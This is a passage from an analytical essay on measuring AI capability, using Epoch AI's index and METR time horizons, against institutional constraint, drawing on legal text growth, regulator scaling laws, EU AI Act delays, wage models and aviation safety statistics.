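
where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The link function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI uses the logistic function,

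σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which gives 27% when x is −1, 50% when x is 0, 73% when x is 1 and 88% when x is 2. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark connect the two.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage growth on it is therefore not meaningful. A rise from 150 to 166 is 10.7%, but if Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same progress would be a rise from 50 to 66, or 32%.

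METR's time horizon starts from how long skilled people take over each task. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, and it runs each AI model six times on each task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of human time. In symbols,

chance of success = σ(β × (ln T − ln t)),

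where t is how long the task takes a person, β is the slope, and T is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals T, the chance is 50%. If a model has a horizon of two hours and a 60% chance on one-hour tasks, the curve gives it a 40% chance on four-hour tasks.

This is the same equation as the index's, with ln T as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. Epoch AI publishes the capability itself, while METR converts it back into hours, so Epoch AI's graph is roughly a straight line and METR's an exponential. The following figures from Epoch AI show this, and the last column is calculated from them.

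| Model | Released | Capabilities index | Time horizon (minutes) | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 | 1.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 | 2.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 91 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 289 | 5.8 |

When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. The match is close but not exact, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same index score but Claude Opus 4.5 has twice the time horizon. Both time horizons have wide margins of error, and a model's index score and time horizon sometimes come from different settings.

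Scores have risen considerably since GPT-5. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra's time horizon is about a working week. It scores 16 points above GPT-5, and at five points per doubling, that gain would predict a horizon of about 21 hours, roughly half the reported figure. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, and METR (2026) acknowledged about an earlier revision that new tasks slightly change the quantity it is estimating.

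### How large was one step?

METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, this one update added more capability (426 minutes) than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes).

On a logarithmic scale, the step is log₂(719/293), or about 1.3 doublings. There were nearly 13 doublings between GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds, and Opus 4.5, so the update added about a tenth as many doublings as the previous six years. In minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 25 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but in doublings it is slightly smaller.

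Opus 4.6's horizon is uncertain enough that the real step could be much smaller, but better data would not settle which reading is right. The logarithmic reading is closer to how people normally talk about ability. Suppose each extra level of difficulty doubles the time a task takes a person. A model that gains one level a year then doubles its horizon every year, even though it is improving at a steady pace. The exponential growth would come from how long people take over hard tasks, and any steadily improving test-taker would show it.

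The other reading has some merit, because employers pay for labour by the hour, and an AI that can take over a day's work may be more than twice as useful as one that needs a new assignment every half-day. But usefulness is different from ability, and a graph of time horizons doesn't show that either is growing exponentially.

The logarithm of the time humans take on a task is not a proper interval scale either. When Nguyen and Fithian converted that time into difficulty for AI, they found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

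The size of the gap also depends on the choice of reading. With constraint two years behind capability, the earlier calculation gave a ratio of about 11 when capability doubles every seven months and about 100 when it doubles every 3.6 months. Counted in doublings, those gaps are 3.4 and 6.7, so the faster pace makes the gap about twice as large instead of about nine times as large.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

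Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon doubled every 7.2 months before April 2024 and every 3.9 months afterwards, close to METR's figures. Epoch AI also found a similar acceleration in METR's data, starting in October 2024.

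Part of this acceleration could come from the tests. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Changing the mix of tests can make progress seem faster even if no skill is improving faster. Suppose knowledge improves by 2 units a year and reasoning by 10. An index that weights them equally rises by 6 units a year. If new tests raise the weight of reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 8.4 units a year.

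METR's measure could have a similar flaw, because its shortest tasks are single actions and its longer ones are chains of actions. Raising a model's reliability from 99% to 99.9% per action barely changes its score on a one-action task, but it raises the chance of getting 100 actions in a row right from 37% to 90%. If one curve covers both kinds of task, steady improvement may look like acceleration as models move from the short tasks to the long ones. The two measures would then agree because they share a distortion, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

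This explanation has two weaknesses. First, the index already estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so steeper benchmarks alone should not distort it. The distortion requires benchmarks whose curves have different shapes, or a changing balance of skills. Second, nobody has shown that either effect is large enough to nearly double the measured rate.

If Nguyen and Fithian's conversion is right, however, the horizons understate the acceleration after October 2024. The leading horizon rose from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, doubling about every eight months, in the range where they found that extra length added little difficulty. It then doubled about every four months up to GPT-5, in the range where extra length added more difficulty.

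Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted the results of later models. The index, the time horizon and a separate index of mathematics all accelerated. On these three, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Scores on the fourth, a set of machine-learning programming tasks called WeirdML, rose in a straight line.

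The WeirdML results are what one would expect if the acceleration came from the choice of tests. Epoch AI offers another explanation: WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them for those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to reliably detect a change in the rate of progress. The acceleration in mathematics and programming is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers.

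The same doubt applies to more recent claims. Mowshowitz reports that faster progress on the index is part of the evidence for a twofold speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025. That progress counts as a doubling of speed only if a point gained near 160 represents the same gain in capability as a point gained near 140.

### Can better units solve the problem?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It cautions that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index. It also says that single values mean nothing alone, and that only relative changes in slope show faster or slower progress.

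The equal steps depend on the logistic function, however, and other functions would give different ones. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 88% to 95% are almost equal under the logistic function, at 0.99 and 0.95 units. Under the complementary log-log function, an alternative that statisticians use when success and failure aren't symmetric, they are 0.79 and 0.35 units, so the first is more than twice the second. Because the index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, changing the function would probably not change the broad trend, but it could easily change a comparison between two particular steps.

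Games come closer to having a natural unit of capability. Chess ratings predict the odds of winning, and one can convert them to a strength scale with a true zero, where doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent. This works because being good at chess is nearly the same as beating other players. Most of what people want or fear from technology is not a two-player contest with fixed rules.

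Time also has a true zero and equal steps, which is the main attraction of METR's measure. But how long a task takes depends on who does it. METR says its two-hour tasks take two hours for someone with little background, such as a new employee, and a professional who knew the context would probably be faster. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

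METR doesn't claim that the horizon measures capability in general, and says that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, using less detailed data. METR reports similar exponential trends in those fields, but with horizons of different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or more.

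Naam's estimates of particular models' horizons, based on their index scores, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, at an 80% success rate. A constant factor would not change the doubling time, so it cannot explain why OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly.

Money is another natural unit, and for many purposes the best one. What people pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, without anyone having to define intelligence. But prices also depend on competition, wages and how quickly firms adapt, so revenue can rise sharply without any change in a model's abilities. Market value can also be a poor guide to danger, because a recipe for a deadly virus might sell for almost nothing and still raise the hazard more than any product on sale.

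### Rankings, dated thresholds and measured effects

Rankings stay the same under any change of scale that preserves order. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5 on any reasonable weighting of the benchmarks, but the order of close rivals depends on the task. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

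The dates on which models pass a fixed test also show progress without requiring a scale of ability. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, in March 2023, but 1% on a mock version of a demanding American mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems 29 months later, in August 2025. Thresholds also suit hazards that appear only when capability passes some level, provided the test is connected with the danger, which a school arithmetic test is not.

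The date at which a forecast has AI reaching a given time horizon doesn't depend on whether one plots hours or their logarithms. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from a working week of 40 hours, they will reach a working month of 167 hours in a little over seven months. The forecast can fail because the trend changes or because the tests stop working. Cotra noted in March 2026 that METR's benchmark had too few very long tasks to distinguish well between the best models, and that METR had guessed the human time for many of the long tasks instead of measuring it. In November, Kinniment and colleagues wrote in their title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

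One can also measure what a technology changes when people use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which researchers randomly gave participants one of two AI models and up to eight hours to make a machine-learning program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Hours of human work are a ratio scale, so "1.8 times as fast" can be taken literally, but the figure applies only to that task and those two models.

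A high score on an index may be a poor guide to how well a model does real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

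## Measuring institutional constraint

Researchers can test what an AI model can do. Institutions are harder to test, because the real test of a safeguard against disaster is whether the disaster happens. People who want to measure constraint usually count what institutions produce or use, such as laws, inspectors and money. These counts are proxies for constraint, which nobody can measure directly.

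| What one could count | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Words or chapters of law | Whether anyone enforces or obeys the rules, and whether they concern anything dangerous |
| Regulators and their budgets | Whether their work prevents harm, and how much more there is to supervise |
| Governance scores | How well a government handles any particular technology |
| Compliance | Whether following the rules makes anyone safer |
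| Harm prevented | Nothing important, but nobody can observe the accidents that did not happen |

Suppose a safety rule applies to 80% of dangerous factories, half of those obey it, and obeying it prevents 90% of accidents. If all the factories are equally dangerous, the rule prevents 36% of accidents (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). Now suppose the legislature doubles the length of the rule so that it applies to every factory, but the longer rule is so confusing that only 40% obey it. The rule still prevents 36% of accidents, so doubling the amount of law has not increased the constraint.

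Staff and budgets have a true zero, so their growth rates are meaningful, but they measure the resources put into constraint rather than how much constraint results. If an agency's budget and its inspectors' pay both rise 3% a year, the agency can afford no more inspections than before.

Governance scores have a different weakness. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, for example, combine surveys and expert ratings into a score for each country. The Bank set the world average at zero every year for most of the indicators' history. If every country had improved equally, no score would have changed, so the scores could not show whether institutions worldwide were keeping up with technology.

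### The growth of legal text

Legal text is the best-documented measure of institutional constraint. Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, analysed all the federal statutes of the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. In both countries the word count grew by more than half, an average of at least 1.7% a year. They found this striking because both legal systems were already fully developed in 1994.

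Other counts of the same laws give different growth rates. The United States Code, the official collection of federal statutes, grew from 2,000 chapters to 2,723, or 1.3% a year. In Germany, the number of acts longer than about a paragraph rose from around 1,550 to over 1,800 by 2005. The authorities then deliberately cut the number to about 1,550 by 2011, and it rose to about 1,600 by 2018. Overall, German law grew by about 0.1% a year in acts, compared with at least 1.7% a year in words.

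None of these figures shows that law grows linearly, as people often assume when they contrast it with exponential technology. A straight line through the two American chapter counts gives 2,362 chapters in 2006, halfway through the period. An exponential curve through the same two points gives √(2,000 × 2,723), or 2,334. The difference is 28 chapters, about 1.2%, which is less than one average year's growth. If both trends continued, the exponential would be only 10% higher than the straight line in 2047 and would not be twice as high until about 2137.

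A longer record could make it easier to distinguish linear from exponential growth. In *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code*, Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues (2025) assembled the text of the Code from 1926 to 2023. The older editions existed only as scans with many misread letters, so the researchers corrected the errors with a language model and checked samples by hand. The 1926 edition still contained so many mistakes that they left it out of their statistical checks, so the more reliable record begins in 1934. If the Code grew by an average of 1.3% a year from 1934 to 2023, a straight line and an exponential curve with the same endpoints would differ by 17% at the midpoint, which is enough to notice. The paper describes the total number of words as rising steadily, which fits either curve, but the researchers have published the data for others to test.

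Their text can also be used to estimate lag in years, by comparing when technologies came into use with when related terms entered the Code. "Cybersecurity", "data breach" and "genetic information", for example, entered in the 2000s. The estimate would be rough, because a new word may appear in a law that only funds research, and an old law against fraud may already cover fraud by computer.

A bigger problem with counting words is that most of the new law has little to do with dangerous technology. Katz and colleagues trace the growth mainly to the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it. Financial regulation also grew quickly in both countries. The title of the US Code that grew most in proportion to its size covers the flag and seal, the seat of government and the states. Environmental law also grew strongly, and some of it restrains technology, but the total word count is a poor measure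 of that restraint.

Word counts can also miss much legislative work. If a legislature replaces an obsolete 1,000-word rule with a much better one of the same length, the total doesn't change. Katz and colleagues measured net growth, and they think actual activity is probably much higher. More text can also make law less effective. As American law gained sections and German law gained cross-references, readers had to combine information from more places to understand a single rule.

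Statutes are also only part of the law. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) adds regulations, which executive agencies make under powers from the legislature, for the years 1998 to 2019. It finds that regulations increasingly dominate American federal law, while statutes still dominate in Germany. Counting only statutes would therefore miss a growing share of American rules. Coupette and colleagues still leave out court decisions and state and local law, and they stress that they measure "law in books" rather than "law in action".

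Katz and colleagues mention that the number of patents the United States grants each year roughly tripled from 1994 to 2018, which is growth of about 4.7% a year. Legal text grew at about 1.7%. These rates are close to the 5% and 2% used as an example earlier, but they don't directly measure g and k. The patent figure counts yearly additions, while the legal text figure counts an accumulated total. Patents also aren't a unit of capability, since a patent may protect a better bottle cap or a better vaccine. Katz and colleagues say that the patent figure has little bearing on their findings.

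### How much regulation a growing system needs

Even a perfect count of constraint would not show whether there was enough of it. *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?* (Yang, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with a model of both cells and human organisations. Members of a system, such as genes or employees, sometimes get in one another's way. Two proteins may interfere with each other, or two employees may duplicate work. The system can tolerate a conflict, add a regulator to manage it, or separate the members involved.

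Suppose first that everyone deals with everyone else. A system with f working members contains f(f − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has a probability μ (mu) of conflict, the expected number of conflicts is μf(f − 1)/2. If each regulator can manage θ (theta) conflicts, and costs less than those conflicts would, the system needs

r = μf(f − 1) / (2θ)

regulators. When f is large, this is almost proportional to f², so doubling the size of the system quadruples the number of regulators.

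Now suppose the system divides its members into compartments of η (eta) members each, and conflicts arise only inside compartments. There are f/η compartments, and each has μη(η − 1)/2 conflicts. The total number of regulators is

r = (f/η) × μη(η − 1) / (2θ) = f × μ(η − 1) / (2θ).

If compartments stay the same size, everything after f is constant, so doubling the system's size only doubles the number of regulators. The table uses invented values: a 1% chance of conflict for each pair, ten conflicts per regulator, and compartments of 100.

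| Working members | Conflicts if everyone mixes | Regulators if everyone mixes | Regulators with compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 199 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 500 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 19,990 | 1,999 | 99 |

As a fully mixed system grows, it eventually needs more regulators than its workers can support. In an example by Yang and colleagues, each pair of workers has a 20% chance of conflict, each regulator manages ten conflicts, and each regulator uses half as much as a worker produces. At about 200 workers, there are roughly 4,000 conflicts, and the 400 regulators needed to manage them use everything the workers produce.

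If the model applies to technology, constraint may have to grow faster than capability. Suppose the number of technologies in use grows 5% a year and any two might interact dangerously. The number of dangerous pairs then grows about 10% a year, and so does the constraint that society needs. If society can keep technologies apart, as circuit breakers between regional electricity grids stop a failure from spreading, the constraint it needs grows only 5% a year. Separation can therefore reduce the need for more rules.

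Yang and colleagues compared this model with data by fitting r = r₀N^β, where N is a system's total size and β is the scaling exponent. A system twice as large has 2^β times as many regulators. The last two columns below are calculated from their exponents.

| System | Regulators counted | Exponent β | Regulators when size doubles | Change in regulators per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bacterial genomes | Regulatory genes | 1.65 | 3.14 times | +57% |
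| US cities | Lawyers | 1.28 | 2.43 times | +21% |
| US federal agencies | Managers | 0.94 | 1.92 times | −4% |
| Norwegian companies | Managers | 0.91 | 1.88 times | −6% |
| US universities (bachelor's level and above) | Managers | 0.85 | 1.80 times | −10% |
| South Korean companies | Managers | 0.72 | 1.65 times | −18% |

The order of the exponents is roughly what the model predicts. Proteins drift around inside a bacterium and can meet almost any other protein, people in a city mix fairly freely, and companies divide people into departments. But no exponent reaches 2, and several are clearly below 1, which the simplest model does not predict. Yang and colleagues suggest that large organisations gain economies of scale. They judged how mixed each system was from general knowledge rather than measuring it, so the agreement is less impressive.

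There is some evidence that the variety of occupations matters as well as size. Industries with a wider mix of occupations had more managers than their size alone would predict, with a correlation of 0.59. Among federal agencies the correlation was only 0.20. New technology often creates new kinds of work, so it could increase the need for coordination even in an organisation that stays the same size.

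These exponents describe how many regulators a system has, which may be more or fewer than it needs. Evolution has had a long time to remove useless regulatory genes, but a company can keep useless managers for years. Managers and lawyers also spend most of their time on ordinary disputes and coordination, so counting them is a poor way to measure protection against catastrophe. The counts also leave out the time everyone else spends complying with rules.

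The exponents also come from comparing systems of different sizes, and Yang and colleagues warn that the same system may behave differently as it grows over time. At any one time, larger American universities have fewer managers per employee, yet the cost of running universities has risen over the years. Both can be true if universities of every size have added managers. For example, suppose the number of managers per employee doubled over 30 years for Norwegian companies of every size. A company that doubled in size over that period would end up with about 3.8 times as many managers, but we would expect only 1.9 times as many from comparing companies in any single year.

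### Rules on paper and rules in force

A law can exist for years before anyone has to obey it. For example, the European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU published the final version in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery.

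In July 2026, the EU postponed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by a year, to 2 August 2028. The first set of duties will have been law for more than three years before it applies. If the AI time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double more than four times during the 16-month postponement alone.

Slow legislators were only part of the reason for the postponement. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacted it, they blamed late national arrangements for supervising and certifying AI systems and late technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. In May 2023, the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October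 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time. She considers the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive and the 2026 changes mostly cosmetic. If she is right, even full application of the Act would be a poor measure of constraint, because some of its requirements would add cost without adding much safety.

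The regulation that postponed these duties would count as an increase in constraint if constraint were measured by the volume of law, because it added several pages. It did add a constraint by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the regulation's adoption. The EU's ban on other AI practices had applied since February 2025. The same institutions can act quickly on a specific abuse and slowly on duties that depend on unfinished technical work, and a single figure for "the lag of European AI law" would hide that difference.

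Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, instead proposes measuring several lags for embodied AI, which is AI that controls robots and other machines. The lags are how long the use of these machines and its effects on work take to become visible, how long institutions then take to respond, and how long help takes to reach the workers and regions affected. Only substantive responses count, such as a new enforceable duty, a formal review or money for retraining, and not public statements or early consultations.

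Measuring lag in years is better than counting laws, because the same unit applies to a statute, a court case and a retraining scheme. However, Liu's definition does not specify whether a new duty counts from the day a legislature adopts it or the day it applies, and for the AI Act those days are years apart. A short lag can also be misleading if officials see few of the cases. If a regulator acts within a month on every case reported to it, but companies report only one case in ten, its measured lag is a month even though it misses 90% of cases. Liu therefore wants figures on coverage alongside the lags. Existing statistics don't include them, since they count industrial robots per worker but do not record which tasks the robots have taken over.

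A rule that is in force and widely obeyed may still achieve little. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) reviewed 130 studies of AI governance and concluded that traditional oversight shows "high procedural maturity but alarming scientific immaturity". They mean that organisations have plenty of checklists and sign-offs but little evidence that these reduce harm. Procedures are much easier to count than results. For example, a company can report that it completed all its risk assessments without knowing whether any of them prevented an accident.

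However, their review only weakly supports the claim. They report finding 4,286 records in five databases, but their table of results from the same databases adds up to 589. Readers cannot tell how thorough the search was or whether the 130 studies are typical.

### Does law really lag behind technology?

Aspray and Doty (2023), in *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?*, review the case for and against what they call the outpacing argument. They set out 12 arguments for it, each based on a weakness in how governments make policy, mostly in the United States. They also offer four brief criticisms of it and three longer ones. They concentrate on computing and communications, the fields people most closely associate with the argument, but think their criticisms also apply to fields such as genetic engineering.

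Counting the arguments, twelve on one side and seven on the other, does not establish which side is right. Slow procedures could make law late, and several of them may contribute to the same delay. But showing that law is late requires deciding when it was due, and Ogburn's idea of cultural lag had the same difficulty.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, questions the idea that law and technology are in a race. The metaphor treats each as if it were at some measurable stage of progress, and she finds nothing in the literature to justify this. She does think the metaphor contains an insight, since some inventions let people do things that nobody could do before, and existing rules may not suit the new conduct. Other inventions, such as the electric can opener, raise no legal question.

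She identifies four kinds of legal problem that new technology can cause. The first three examples in the table are hers, and the remedies are illustrations.

| Problem | Example | A possible remedy | Effect on the amount of statute law |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conduct needs a special law | Railways endangered workers and nearby communities | Pass a safety law | Rises |
| Nobody is sure how existing law applies | Does data stored in a computer count as writing? | Let a court decide | None |
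| Existing law covers too much or too little | Privacy and discrimination laws left gaps for people at risk of genetic disease | Amend the law | Rises or falls |
| Existing law rests on a premise that is no longer true | Britain once required a person to walk ahead of motor vehicles | Repeal the law | Falls |

If Bennett Moses is right, the amount of law is a bad measure of whether law has caught up with technology, since catching up sometimes means repealing laws. The EU's 2026 regulation dealt with two of the problems she describes. It added a special law against sexual deepfakes, and it narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because the old one risked treating AI as high-risk even when a failure would endanger nobody.

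Her analysis also explains why counting the years until a new statute passes can exaggerate the lag. A court may settle a question under existing law long before the legislature acts, and an agency may already have the power to make rules. But she does not show that law keeps up. Where a technology creates a new danger that only a special law can control, people are exposed to that danger until the law takes effect, whether or not law as a whole can be said to be at some stage of progress.

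People have long complained that law lags behind technology. Bennett Moses finds the complaint in writing about railways, test-tube babies, computers and the internet. Lawyers had already published two treatises on railway law by 1858. This history could mean either that law falls behind with each new technology and then catches up, or that it has never caught up and people moved on to a newer complaint.

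Marchant's claim that oversight is falling further behind implies a growing lag between when people can first do something dangerous with a technology and when an effective rule comes into force. A fair test would measure this lag for a list of technologies chosen before anyone knew how the law had responded to them. Collections of famous cases can't test the claim, because writers choose cases in which the law was late.

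A lag between technology and law isn't always bad. Someone who thinks most early regulation is premature would see a long lag as a good sign. Downes's *The Laws of Disruption* is the source of the best-known statement that technology outpaces law, but *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) describes Downes as generally a cheerleader for the results.

### Can ethical constraint be measured?

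Russell's version of the argument contrasts knowledge with wisdom, which is harder to measure than law. Amin and colleagues try to measure something similar with a "Moral Check Index", which a developer would calculate before releasing an AI system. The index would be based on the quality of the developer's risk forecasts, the reasons it recorded for its safety rules, and tests by people who try to make the system misbehave. The developer could release the system only if the index was at least 80, and one critical failure would reduce the index to zero.

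The automatic zero is a good idea because it prevents a problem that Sienicki and Sienicki warned about, where a single total hides a fatal weakness behind strengths elsewhere. It works only if the weakness has been listed as critical. But the index at most ranks developers, so nobody can meaningfully subtract a developer's score from a measure of capability.

Its thresholds also show how easily a precise number can fail to measure what it is for. Amin and colleagues require a developer's forecasts of danger to have a Brier score of 0.25 or less. The Brier score is the average of

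(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A developer that gave every danger a 50% chance would score exactly 0.25 and pass, although its forecasts contained no information. If only one danger in 100 came about, a developer that always forecast a zero chance would score 0.01 and pass easily. Its single mistake could be the catastrophe that the forecasts were supposed to prevent.

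Surveys of moral attitudes have a different problem. Many people once thought in vitro fertilisation unnatural, and far fewer do now, so a survey that tracked their objections would have recorded a steep decline. That decline could be read as a loss of moral restraint, or as people learning that the technique was safe and helped infertile couples. The survey answers alone aren't enough to tell which reading is right, because that depends on whether the original objections were right.

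A more practical approach is to count how often people show restraint when it goes against their interests. One could record how often companies delay a product after it fails a safety test, or how often scientists abandon an experiment that reviewers consider too dangerous. These proportions have a true zero and relate directly to the hazard. They don't separate ethics from law, since a company may delay a product out of conscience or fear of a lawsuit. They also depend on companies and scientists reporting the tests they fail, and those with the least restraint have the most reason not to report them.

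## Judging the race by its results

Economists have used wages to compare technology with schooling, which also share no unit. New technology increases employers' demand for educated workers, and schools and colleges supply them. If demand grows faster than supply, educated workers' pay rises relative to everyone else's. Jan Tinbergen proposed this "race between education and technology" in 1974, and Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz later applied it to American history.

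### What wages reveal

The model appears in Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, as

ln(w_S / w_U) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(L_S / L_U)].

Here w_S and w_U are the wages of college graduates and of workers who stopped at high school, and L_S and L_U are the amounts of labour each group supplies. D is the relative demand for graduates, which technology raises. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. Autor and colleagues estimate from American data for 1914 to 2017 that a 10% rise in the relative supply of graduates lowers their wage premium by about 6%, which makes σ about 1.62. Other studies usually put σ between 1 and 2.5.

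Nobody measures D. Economists work it out from the other terms:

growth of demand = growth of supply + σ × growth of relative wages.

The table applies this to two periods. The yearly growth rates come from the paper, and the columns for σ = 1 and σ = 2.5 are calculated from them.

| Period | Graduates' relative wage | Relative supply | Demand if σ = 1 | Demand if σ = 1.62 | Demand if σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
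| 1939–1979 | −0.22% | 3.07% | 2.85% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 1979–2017 | 0.72% | 2.13% | 2.85% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

In every version of the estimate, the supply of graduates grew faster than demand before 1979, and the reverse was true afterwards. Graduates earned about 49% more than high-school leavers in 1979 and 96% more in 2017. Whether technology sped up depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. If σ is 1, demand grew at the same rate in both periods, and the premium rose only because the supply of graduates grew more slowly.

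The inferred demand also includes the effects of anything the model leaves out. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that stronger unions and more equal pay norms may have held the premium down before 1979. They call it puzzling that their model implies slower growth in demand for graduates from the early 1990s, just as computers were spreading. Another explanation, offered in the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium*, is that graduates and other workers became easier to substitute for each other. Lawrence Katz's *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, an update to 2023, cites work in which adding the minimum wage to the model makes the slowdown smaller.

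For risk, the equivalent of the wage premium is the hazard rate. In the power-law model, a falling hazard means that constraint is growing fast enough to outweigh capability, regardless of the units used for either. Economists can also infer technological change from the wage premium because they can count graduates, but no measure of constraint is good enough to infer capability from the hazard in the same way. They also get new wage data every month, whereas researchers have to estimate the hazard from disasters.

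### Flying

Commercial aviation has had enough disasters to measure how its risk has changed. According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), Western-built jets made 1.8 million flights in 1965, 11.2 million in 1985, 23.3 million in 2005 and 35.2 million in 2025. Meanwhile, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra described in MIT News' *Study*, passengers' risk of dying roughly halved every decade, falling from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

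Total harm is harm per use multiplied by the amount of use. The next table uses figures from *Flying safer than ever* by Hayes, who works for the aviation data firm Cirium. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Period | Passengers killed per year | Passengers carried per death | Passengers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | About 1,000 | 1.8 million | 1.8 billion |
| 2000–2009 | 680 | 3.5 million | 2.4 billion |
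| 2010–2019 | 304 | 12.9 million | 3.9 billion |
| 2020–2024 | 137 | 27 million | 3.7 billion |

From the 1990s to the 2010s, the number of air passengers grew about 4% a year and each passenger's risk of dying fell about 9% a year, so total deaths fell about 6% a year. If capability means the number of people flying, constraint clearly won this race.

A 7% yearly fall in the risk per flight would not have offset the growth in flights at every point in aviation's history. Airbus's count of flights grew about 17% a year from 1965 to 1975, partly because jets were replacing propeller aircraft. At that pace, total deaths would still have risen by about 8% a year. Deaths passed 2,000 in some years of the 1970s, according to Proto Thema's *Global aviation fatalities in accidents increased but the relative risk is decreasing* (2026).

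The totals do not show who or what made flying safer. A collision-warning system, for example, is both a safeguard and a new technology. Comparing airlines helps a little, since they buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 for airlines on its safety-audit register and 2.55 for the rest. This suggests good oversight matters, but audited airlines may also be richer and use better airports.

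Even in aviation, a single year's deaths are a poor measure of risk. IATA counted fewer accidents in 2025 than in 2024, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394, and two crashes caused 77% of the 2025 deaths. The total also depends on which crashes are counted. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives only 67 deaths on board for 2025, mainly because it leaves out the Air India crash, which killed 241 people on board. Investigators had not determined the cause of that crash.

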